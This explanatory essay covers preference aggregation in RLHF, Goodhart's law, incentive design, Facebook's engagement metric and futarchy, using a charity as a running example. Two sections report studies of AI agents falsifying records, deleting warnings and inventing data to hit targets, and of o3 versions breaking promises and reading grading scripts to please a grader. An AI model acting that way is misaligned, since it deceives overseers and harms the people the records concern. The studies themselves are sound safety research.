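P(a chosen over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If two options have equal scores, each wins half the time. An option that scores one unit higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two units higher wins 88 per cent. The program picks the scores that make the observed answers most likely.

When a single person sometimes hesitates, it makes sense to infer how strongly they prefer an option from how often they choose it. Someone who chooses the lease over the clinic 73 per cent of the time probably likes it a little more. When many people answer, the same 73 per cent could mean that about a quarter of them strongly prefer the clinic, but the model treats their disagreement as one person's hesitation.

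Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores then rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts, provided that each option can have any score, there is plenty of data and all pairs are equally likely to come up. An option's Borda count here is the average share of people who prefer it to another option. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two orders must match.

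For the 23 residents, the fitted function would therefore rank the clinic first, although a majority prefers the lease to it. In the opening example, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so it scores about 0.4 units higher than B, however strongly the two enthusiasts feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, while a few miss information they badly need.

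The Borda count amounts to another rescaling, in which each person's utility for an option becomes its percentile among all the options. Very strong feelings usually count for less than they would in an average. This hurts the poorer students, but it can also stop a few fanatics from deciding the result. If disagreement is equally large and similar in form for every option, the fitted order matches the order of average utilities. But no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone.

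They also propose detecting the problem by fitting a range of scores for each option instead of one. They tested this on comparisons Anthropic collected, in which some people chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When they used the bottom of the fitted range as the score, that share fell to 13 per cent for one version of the method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The charity could likewise treat a wide range of scores as a sign that its nurse and debt adviser are answering different questions.

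### Duplicates, cycles and strategic answers

One well-known weakness of Borda counts is that adding a near-duplicate option can change the winner. Suppose three of five residents prefer the lease to the clinic, but the board lists the clinic twice, at two almost identical sites, and everyone slightly prefers the first site. The first site gets 7 points, the lease 6 and the second site 2, so the clinic wins even though the lease beats each site by three to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF inherits this tendency to pass over an option that would win every head-to-head contest.

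Chatbots produce many near-duplicates because they can word the same answer in many different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options that are similar to many others. Someone must still decide which options count as similar.

Restricting the form of the function causes a different problem. Hanson's random packages need a function of measured quantities, such as a weighted sum, that can score packages nobody has seen. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a weighted sum fitted in the usual way can rank one option above another even when everyone prefers the other. The same weights must apply to every comparison, so the program may fit the more common or influential comparisons at the expense of a unanimous one. If the charity fits such a function, it should check the result against any choices on which all its residents agreed.

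A cycle like the one among the 23 residents has no natural winner, so some researchers would choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in head-to-head votes. For the 23 residents, it gives the lease a chance of 7 in 11, the advice line 3 in 11 and the clinic, which won the Borda count, only 1 in 11. Halpern and colleagues report that when people answer as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the worst-case loss of average utility under maximal lotteries is close to the smallest that any rule using anonymous comparisons can guarantee. Random choice suits chatbots, which already vary their answers, but a charity might struggle to explain it to families whose preferred option lost.

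Asking each person to make more than one comparison also helps, because with only one each, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart under fairly mild conditions, provided the organisation records which answers came from the same person.

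All these methods rely on raters answering honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Strategy-proof methods fully protect against such manipulation, but with k raters any of them can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility.

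Their compromise is to estimate each rater's weights separately, take the median weight for each feature, and allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Raters then gain little by misreporting, and the result approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and answers grow. The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. A charity with a fixed budget can't do this, because money spent on preventing wheezing can't also pay heating bills.

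### Who gives the scores

An aggregation rule can only combine the ratings of people who were asked for them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the comparisons used to train chatbots typically come from paid annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling answers from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't produce society's preferences. Even people who take part can be given too little weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites several studies that found RLHF gives minority groups less weight.

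If the charity surveys the people who used its advice line, it will miss everyone who gave up waiting for an answer. Those who return the form may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of 10,000 callers would score the line 8 and half would score it 4, so the true mean is 6. If 30 per cent of the satisfied callers reply but only 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones do, the charity gets 1,500 eights and 500 fours, with a mean of 7.

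The charity could give more weight to replies from age groups or districts that replied less often. This works only if those who replied resemble the rest of their group, and in every group dissatisfied callers may be less likely to reply. Phoning a random sample of callers and trying repeatedly to reach them would be slower but more reliable. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. They add that small children may need somebody to answer for them. This matters here because children with asthma are among the people the charity most wants to help, and none of them would fill in its form.

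Equal weights are standard in voting, but Conitzer and colleagues mention possible reasons to depart from them, such as experience or raters who influence one another. If one of the charity's five evaluators is a nurse who trained two of the others, their three similar scores provide less information than three independent opinions. Extra weight for expertise is easiest to defend on factual questions, such as how many families will still be in their flats after a year. It is harder to defend on questions such as how much a dry flat matters compared with a paid debt, because a tenant may know more about that than the nurse.

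The board should choose any weights before it sees the scores. In the opening example, counting each enthusiast as a third of a person would change the winner from B to A.

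## What happens when the measure is optimised

Once the charity's board has fixed its metrics, weights and aggregation rule, staff and software will start optimising the score. Some of what they do will help residents, but some will only raise the score. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". People now usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a number is used to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the work it monitors.

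### Four ways a measure and its goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They call the simplest one regressional. It occurs whenever a metric equals the goal plus some error:

M = G + noise

Suppose the charity scores applications relative to the average, so that an average one gets 0. Suppose also that the true benefit and the noise are independent and normally distributed, both with a mean of zero. The best estimate of an application's benefit is then

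E[G|M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half, so a metric of 4 implies an expected benefit of 2. An application usually needs both merit and luck to score that high, and on average each contributes half of the score.

If all the scores are equally noisy, the board should still choose the highest, but expect the benefit to be lower than the score. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A project that scored 3 in a careful evaluation, with a quarter of the noise variance, has an expected benefit of 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, so it beats the project that scored 4. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failures as the easiest kind to overcome, because standard statistics provides this correction.

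The problems are more serious if the noise includes occasional huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme benefits, the highest scores can be negatively correlated with the goal. For example, a charity that picks the few highest-scoring records out of 10,000 may mostly be picking records that contain typing mistakes.

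An extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a metric outside the range where its usual relationship to the goal holds. For example, a gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings in a severe storm no longer predict damage as they do on ordinary days.

In a causal failure, the metric and the goal have tended to rise together, but raising the metric doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model could learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for high scores would then produce longer answers that are no better. The bug that raised Bing's query count by making its results worse was also a causal failure.

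An adversarial failure involves other people or machines with their own goals. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

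### Rewarding one task out of two

Even an accurate metric can do harm if it covers only part of a job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued this in their 1991 article *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. Suppose that each extra hour the worker spends on the measured task takes d hours from the other. If the worker doesn't mind financial risk, the best bonus for an hour's worth of measured work is

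bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what another hour on each task is worth to the employer.

Suppose the charity's director can either find flats or support families who have already moved. Another hour of finding flats is worth £30 to the charity, but takes half an hour from support. If an hour of support is worth £40, the bonus should be 30 − 0.5 × 40 = £10. If support is worth £60, there should be no bonus. A board that considered only the flats would offer the full £30. If the director dislikes risk, a positive bonus should be smaller, because the number of flats found depends partly on luck.

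In the extreme case, the worker finds an hour of either task equally tiring, so any bonus for the measured task draws all the effort away from the unmeasured one. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed salary is best. This assumes that the worker will put in reasonable hours for a salary alone and divide them as the employer asks.

The argument also depends on the tasks competing for effort. If finding flats made supporting families easier, d would be negative and the bonus should exceed £30. When tasks do compete, Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving them to different people. The charity could pay one employee a bonus for finding flats and another a salary for supporting families.

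### Objectives left out of a utility function

AI developers have a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract, since neither can cover everything its author wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system keeps optimising a utility function that leaves something out.

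They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, and true utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers give the system only the first two, because they are easier to measure. With starting values chosen here for illustration, the system might go through these stages:

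| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | System's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below where it started. A designer who checked the results partway through would think the system was working well.

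Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, everything missing from its utility function ends up at the lowest possible level. This could be harmless if that level is tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever objectives the designer chose to include.

The theorem assumes that more of each quantity is always better and that all the quantities compete for limited resources. It also assumes that the system keeps optimising to the limit and that its utility function never changes. Changing the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which can happen because each further gain is worth less or requires giving up more of the other quantities. At least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough to do the damage. In the table, no quantity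 falls below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

A charity with a one-year grant can't optimise anything to the limit, so it may stop while both its score and residents' lives are still improving. The theorem is more relevant to a system that runs for years without supervision.

The paper also examines two ways to prevent the loss. The first is to have the system leave every omitted quantity unchanged. Any rise in its score would then be a real improvement, but this is hard to arrange when the list of quantities is long and unknown. The second is for people to keep updating the function to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees an improvement only if the system does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond.

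### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook changed what it optimised in News Feed, the ranked list of posts that each user sees. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would favour posts that led to conversations and meaningful interactions, particularly between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their wellbeing, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Reporters later obtained internal documents about the results of the change.

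The company also had a commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. KVIA, a Texas television station, reports that Facebook quickly came up with the new metric that December. Facebook called it "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and calculated it from points.

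| What a user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked a post | 1 |
| Gave an emoji reaction, reshared without adding text, or replied to an invitation | 5 |
| Wrote a significant comment or message, or made a significant reshare or RSVP | 30 |

A like earned 1 point, an "angry" reaction 5 and a long comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while an insulting post with ten "angry" reactions and five long comments from people arguing would earn 200. The points measured how much people interacted, but not whether the interaction brought them closer together.

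In 2017, Facebook made each reaction count as much as five likes. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee's warning that this could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

Facebook's 2018 change worked when judged by engagement. In tests that August, it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

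Publishers and politicians adapted to the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while his company's self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India. They also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

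In 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread through long chains of reshares. The following spring, Facebook stopped using predicted spread through such chains to boost posts, but only for civic and health information. Hagey and Horwitz report that when staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A material drop in MSI, which Facebook had introduced to serve users' wellbeing, could therefore stop a change meant to protect them.

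Facebook's ranking formula made it difficult to suppress harmful posts by demoting them. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that scores had no upper limit, so a post with a high enough score could stay near the top even after Facebook demoted it.

Some of the evidence of harm is weak. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the ranking, the Polish party was estimating its own behaviour, and Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Better evidence comes from September 2020, when Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. At least by then, the extra weight on anger seems to have been doing harm without increasing engagement.

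In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to whether people would comment on or share political posts. Reducing political content also has drawbacks. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that seeing news increases people's knowledge and reduces their misperceptions, so hiding it could leave them more vulnerable to misinformation.

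### AI agents with a number to hit

Unlike Facebook's algorithm, which could only reorder posts that people had written, AI agents can edit the records that determine their score. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether they would. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, contains 40 simulated workplace tasks, nearly half of them in healthcare. Each task gives an agent ethical, legal or safety rules and a performance indicator that conflicts with them. Some of the simulated workplaces also have weak checks, such as a script that confirms a safety log exists without reading it.

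Each task has one version that requires the outcome, for example that an analysis must show a significant result, and another that only makes it attractive, by mentioning that a pass means a good chance of acceptance. Four AI models scored each run for severity from 0 to 5, with no model scoring its own runs. A median score of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation.

In the revised 2026 results, the share of runs with violations ranged from 0.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Nine of the twelve models had violations in at least a quarter of their runs. The violations included deleting warnings, inventing data and changing records so that enough cases would qualify.

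Across the 473 cases where a model completed both versions of a task, it broke the rules only slightly more often when the prompt demanded the outcome (34 per cent) than when the prompt only rewarded it (29 per cent). The agent's role could matter much more. In two tasks with almost identical statistical checks, agents preparing a journal submission broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs, compared with 4.5 per cent for agents preparing a grant renewal.

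When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own violations afterwards, seven of the eleven that had committed any called at least 82 per cent of them unethical. Since these models could usually recognise their violations, more explicit rules might not have helped much. Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat such rules as limits on the available actions instead of penalties to weigh against the score.

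Newer models were not reliably safer. Violations fell in five product families and rose in four, including a rise from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

These figures don't show how often agents misbehave at work. Li and colleagues designed the tasks as a stress test, used one agent set-up with the models' randomness set to zero, and had no people check the AI judges' scores. The judges mostly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.81). The model with no observed failures could still have a failure rate of up to 8.8 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound given only 40 scenarios.

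### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's answers. The model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models seek a grader's approval by changing what they believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy does more of what it believes the grader rewards than the other copy does, the model is seeking the grader's approval.

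Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less informative, since models often recognise such statements as a test. The documents also had to give the grader and the developers conflicting preferences. Otherwise, a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume the developers liked it too.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its coding task without it.

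| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly wanted completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, also produced a much larger gap in the late version.

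To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the gaps showed whom each model had been trained to please. They usually did, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Training that taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests also raised the average gap in the grader's favour, from 33 to 86 points on a harmless choice of coding style.

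The upward trend in o3 was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. The researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested, and the versions of o3 they tested were not the product OpenAI released. Even so, the results show that good behaviour under evaluation can be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. If the charity's agent reports honestly only because it expects the evaluators to check, it may report less honestly when they stop.

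### Gaming metrics, flattering raters and lobbying interpreters

Each encoding of the charity's purpose gives the optimiser a different way to raise the score without helping residents.

| Encoding | What a director could do | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Count of people rehoused | Choose families who were about to move anyway | Comparing them with similar families the charity didn't help |
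| Evaluators' ratings | Invite them on the club's best evening of the year | Unannounced visits |
| A panel applying the sentence | Persuade it that "better" means whatever the director's favourite project does | Past decisions and published reasons |

A metric is the easiest of the three to plan around, because the director knows in advance what will count. A panel could refuse to count families who were about to move anyway, even if nobody had foreseen that the director would include them. But panels can be persuaded, and a director who can't change the wording can still try to influence who sits on them.

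Ratings can mislead even when nobody cheats. Under the worked example's assumptions, and with the 21 per cent that Scullen and colleagues attributed to performance, someone rated two points above average by a single rater would be expected to perform only 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 points above it. Choosing the top-rated manager out of hundreds would therefore partly mean choosing the one with the most generous rater. Cheating can distort ratings further, since staff can charm evaluators and members can exaggerate their own ratings.

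An optimiser may also be able to exploit an AI interpreter or rater by trying it repeatedly. Suppose a model wrongly approves 2 per cent of the possible wordings of an unsuitable application. If its mistakes are independent, an applicant who tries 50 wordings has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. A human panel would usually notice 50 versions of the same application. The charity could restore some of that protection by limiting resubmissions and having a person read approvals that follow several refusals.

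### Remedies and what they cost

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) reviews ways to make a measure harder to exploit. A sensible first step is to imagine how someone would cheat the measure before it is launched, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". The charity could ask its staff how they would double the number of people rehoused without helping anyone. Most of the other remedies make the measure slower, less fair or less trusted.

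**Using several metrics.** If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and physical education don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of the missing subjects reduces the pressure to drop them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result supports adding what is missing, but suggests that anything still missing will suffer under enough optimisation. Each extra metric makes the system harder to understand and needs its own check for cheating. Extra metrics also help little if the same trick works on all of them. For example, testing more subjects won't stop pupils from cheating on tests, and it will take up more teaching time.

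**Keeping the measure secret.** People can't aim at a measure they don't know, but they can still work towards the goal if they understand it. Exams work this way, as pupils know the subject but not the questions. The measure tends not to stay secret, because people infer it from who gets rewarded, and secrecy can seem unfair to those who lose out. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for measures that an organisation uses once and then replaces. Secrets may be particularly hard to keep from AI agents. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 searched for or read the grading script in up to a third of runs on some tests.

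Choosing the metric at random after the work is done can discourage gaming. Suppose a charity director's bonus depends on one of four metrics. A trick would raise one of them enough to add £1,000 to the bonus, while the same effort spent on honest work would raise all four, adding £600 whichever one counts. If the director knows which metric will count, the trick pays better. If the board draws one at random afterwards, the trick is worth £250 on average and honest work is still worth £600. This works only if honest work improves most of the metrics and tricks don't. Staff may also resent a bonus that depends on a draw, and random weights won't match what the board cares about.

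**Choosing the metric afterwards.** The board could look at what happened during the year before deciding what to count, and ignore any number that staff had clearly manipulated. But this lets the board reward its friends or justify a decision it had already made. Staff also don't learn how they did until the end of the year. Manheim suggests announcing the full list of metrics in advance and afterwards only allowing some to be dropped or reweighted, preferably by an outsider.

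**Adding human judgement.** Programmers who rate each other's work can mark down code written quickly but carelessly, which a count of lines would reward. Rating takes time away from other work, and Manheim warns that people may respond by "sucking up" or trying to look busy. Colleagues competing for a fixed pot of money also have a reason to mark each other down.

One way to limit maximisation is to stop rewarding results above a set target. A charity could pay its director the same bonus for rehousing 60 families as for rehousing 90. After the sixtieth family, the director would have no financial reason to cut corners, but also none to help more. Limits can also become targets. Manheim cites a rule capping airline crews' hours, after which airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, so some may now work more than before. A fixed target can also still tempt those who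 fall short of it to cheat. In one ODCV-Bench task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a medical trial but found only 30, so it falsified the records of the other 25 people in the database.

Manheim thinks organisations should sometimes do without a metric, because a bad one can be worse than none. However, they may then neglect what they don't measure. A less drastic option is to keep measuring but stop attaching rewards. The charity could use its rehousing figures to find out which housing officers do best and have them train the others. It would have to resist using the same figures for bonuses later. Britain's phonics check, for example, began as a way to identify young children who might struggle with reading, and became a way to grade their teachers and schools.

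## Who sets the utility function and how it is changed

Someone chose to grade schools by the phonics check, and that choice could be reversed. Adding a missing metric, or dropping one that staff have learned to cheat, requires a person or body with the authority to do it. If the charity pays bonuses according to its utility function, whoever can edit the function can influence who receives them.

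### Electing people to edit the function

In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson's default is an elected legislature that votes on edits to an explicit function, because democracies already settle most things that way. In the original proposal, Hanson suggests that representatives start with something simple, such as GDP, and consider one change at a time. Supporters of a change would describe real or hypothetical choices in which the new version picks the better policy, and opponents would describe choices in which the old one does. The representatives would then decide which mistakes are easier to tolerate.

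A member of the charity might propose that the utility function include days of wheezing as well as the number of people rehoused, because counting only people rehoused ranks a lease above an asthma clinic that would help more children. An opponent could reply that the new function might rank the clinic higher even in a year when 30 families were facing eviction.

This partly answers the objection that members will never agree on a measure. They only need a majority for each edit, which is how most organisations already pass budgets that nobody fully likes. But majority votes can cycle, as they did with the 23 residents. Hanson concedes that legislatures may avoid cycling today partly because voters are ignorant, so better information could make it worse. He would favour stable institutions, such as large legislatures whose members have staggered terms. If values change more slowly than beliefs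 about policy, the body that edits the function doesn't need to act quickly.

Hanson also describes a suggestion from Peter McCluskey that avoids negotiating over weights. Representatives would agree only on a pool of hypothetical choices between outcomes. Private groups would propose functions, and juries or the legislature would later decide a random sample of the choices. The official function would be the one that speculators expected to disagree least often with those decisions. Representatives might then argue over which choices to include in the pool. If 90 of the charity's 100 test choices were about housing, a function that badly misjudged debt could still be selected.

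Elected editors can also use the function to get a policy they want. In Hanson's example, representatives who want a certain road add a term that takes a large positive value if it is built. Traders must then agree that building the road would raise welfare. Hanson would let courts strike down such terms, much as they stop tax laws from singling out one person, and says that at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy. A court could easily spot a term that names a road, but would have more trouble with "kilometres of new road per resident", which might be a sincere measure of convenience or a favour to a builder.

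### Using a market price

Under the more radical option on Hanson's list, a nation would make every citizenship tradeable and add up the market value of all its citizenships, real estate and other national assets that have a price. No committee would need to choose weights. The government would then act like the owner of a block of flats, trying to get the highest rents after expenses.

In *What Is Liberal Futarchy?*, Hanson argues that the total price of local assets would reflect how well people achieve their various aims. If a place makes those aims hard to achieve and people can easily leave, they go elsewhere and stop bidding up local asset prices. Prices can also reflect things no official thought to measure. For example, buyers pay more for a house on a quiet street even if no one has listed quiet as an objective.

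Prices reflect what people can pay, which is a drawback for a charity. If the charity dried out 40 damp flats, their value would rise, but the landlord would get the gain. The total would rise just as much if the landlord then replaced the families with richer tenants. Somebody sleeping rough, with nothing to sell and little to spend, would hardly affect it.

Prices also give little weight to the distant future, which is Hanson's main reservation. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit worth £1 million in 100 years counts for about £7,600 today. He would prefer to put a big weight on some long-term goal, such as a million people living in space, and use market value for the rest. He also expects a government judged by prices to try to make more things tradeable. Counting only land and citizenships would prevent this, but it works only if few policies shift value between the assets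 that count and those that don't.

For smaller organisations, the purpose-tied measures that Hanson prefers in *Merkle’s Futarchy* narrow the argument, but each of them still leaves something out.

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Market price, for an investment | Harm to workers, customers or neighbours that doesn't affect the price |
| Attendance, for a conference | Whether anyone learned anything, or came only for the free lunch |
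| People helped, and by how much, for a charity | Nothing in principle, but somebody must define "helped" and measure how much |

Only the charity's row covers the whole purpose, because it keeps the vague word. The investment fund has the easiest task because its owners mostly want the same thing and can look up the price every day.

### What a revision costs

Changing the measure doesn't cancel promises made under the old one. If the charity owes traders or its director money based on how many people it rehouses, it must keep counting them even after the board prefers another measure. Hanson insists on this for futarchy, where every decision leaves traders holding assets defined by the measure in force at the time.

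Suppose each of the charity's bets covers the year traders make it and the next four years. The official measure in 2027 and 2028 is A, the number of people rehoused. In 2029 the board switches to B, which counts only people still in their new home a year later. In 2031 it switches to C, which adds days of wheezing prevented.

| Years | Measure for new bets | Measures to calculate |
|---|---|---|
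| 2027–28 | A | A |
| 2029–30 | B | A, B |
| 2031–32 | C | A, B, C |
| 2033–34 | C | B, C |
| 2035 onwards | C | C |

With two revisions, the charity must calculate a measure it has abandoned for six years. If it revised the measure every year, it would eventually have to calculate five measures at once, or 20 if its bets ran for 20 years. Hanson's simplest national measure adds up welfare over the indefinite future, so officials could never stop calculating any definition that had been used.

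Old measures also continue to influence behaviour. A director whose bonus depends on A until 2032 still gains by moving families into flats they will leave within months, the problem B was meant to fix. The board could buy out the bonus, but the director would want at least as much as she expected to earn from it.

To stop old definitions piling up, Hanson suggests a rolling measure. This year's total would combine this year's welfare with next year's total, as officials define it next year. Merkle's discounted sum has the same form, but the measure being summed stays fixed. In the rolling version, a bet on one definition becomes a bet on the next, so officials need to calculate only the current one. Traders must then forecast politics as well as results. If they expect the next board to stop counting asthma, the clinic will look less valuable today, even though the present board cares about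 asthma. A policy could also raise the total by making a lenient definition more likely. Hanson is wary of letting markets approve anything that changes the political process behind the definition, and a rolling measure makes that caution more important.

### Whether a measure may approve its own replacement

Merkle would let betting markets change how bills pass, choose the president and perhaps appoint the Supreme Court. The markets could also amend the welfare measure, which is the average of citizens' yearly ratings. If traders predict that an amendment would raise the original measure, Merkle finds it difficult to argue for banning the amendment. Merkle expects significant changes to the measure to be rare, since a government with a new measure would stop maximising the old one.

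Some cases of this kind are harmless. Suppose the charity's measure is the number of people rehoused, and its £1 million budget rehouses 100. A donor offers another £1 million if the charity adds children's health to the measure. Even if 40 per cent of the larger budget goes to asthma clinics, the remaining £1.2 million will rehouse 120 people. The amendment therefore raises the charity's score on the old measure, and few members would object.

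The worrying changes are those that affect how people calculate the score. Suppose the charity's measure is the average score from three evaluators, and somebody proposes letting the director choose them. Traders expect the average to rise from 6 to 9, so they approve. The next year a member proposes bringing back the old evaluators. Traders expect this to lower the average to 6, so they reject it, and the director's choices stay in place from then on. Hanson calls changes like this "self-supporting".

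Hanson would bar markets from approving any policy that substantially and systematically influences how officials define or measure welfare, and independent courts would decide which policies do. Even a treaty in which two nations agree to count each other's welfare would be split, with representatives voting on the weights and markets judging the rest.

This requires the courts to decide what counts as an attack on the measure, which is difficult. Training the charity's evaluators would change their scores, but so would repainting the youth club before they visit, and neither is obviously an attack. It also leaves open who appoints the judges. Still, a disputed ruling on evaluators is easier to recover from than giving a director permanent power to choose them.

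Merkle comes close to the same position in places. Merkle describes a "nightmare scenario" in which the government stimulates the pleasure centres of citizens' brains so that everybody always reports a perfect year. Merkle therefore says some of the mechanisms for evaluating the measure may have to be unchangeable, but warns that a mistake in them could never be undone. In the paper's summary, Merkle calls the measure "unmodifiable", which is hard to reconcile with letting markets amend it.

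A rule can fall between being fixed and being changeable by any majority of traders. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson considers two levels of rules. The deeper rules would limit what the ordinary level could do, as a constitution limits laws, and proposals at the deeper level would be less frequent and harder to approve. The charity could let its markets choose projects every month, but require a two-thirds vote of members at two annual meetings to change who evaluates the projects.

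### Catching a mistake in the measure

Representatives may need a year to fix a badly written function, and a market can do a lot of damage in that time. Hanson's solution is a second market that can veto proposals. A proposal passes if traders expect it to raise welfare as defined today, unless traders in the second market clearly expect it to lower welfare as officials will define it after a delay of, say, a year.

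Suppose a landlord offers to lease the charity an unheated office block that could house 200 people. The lease would raise the count of people rehoused, so the first market approves it. Anyone who sees the problem can bet that the board will soon require heating and that, under the new definition, the lease will make the charity's results worse. If enough traders agree, the veto blocks the lease before anyone moves in.

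The veto works only if someone notices the flaw before the decision and the board is willing and able to correct it. It also gives an advantage to board members who privately know what the next definition will be. Hanson accepts this as a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding bad decisions.

### Governing by the price of a token

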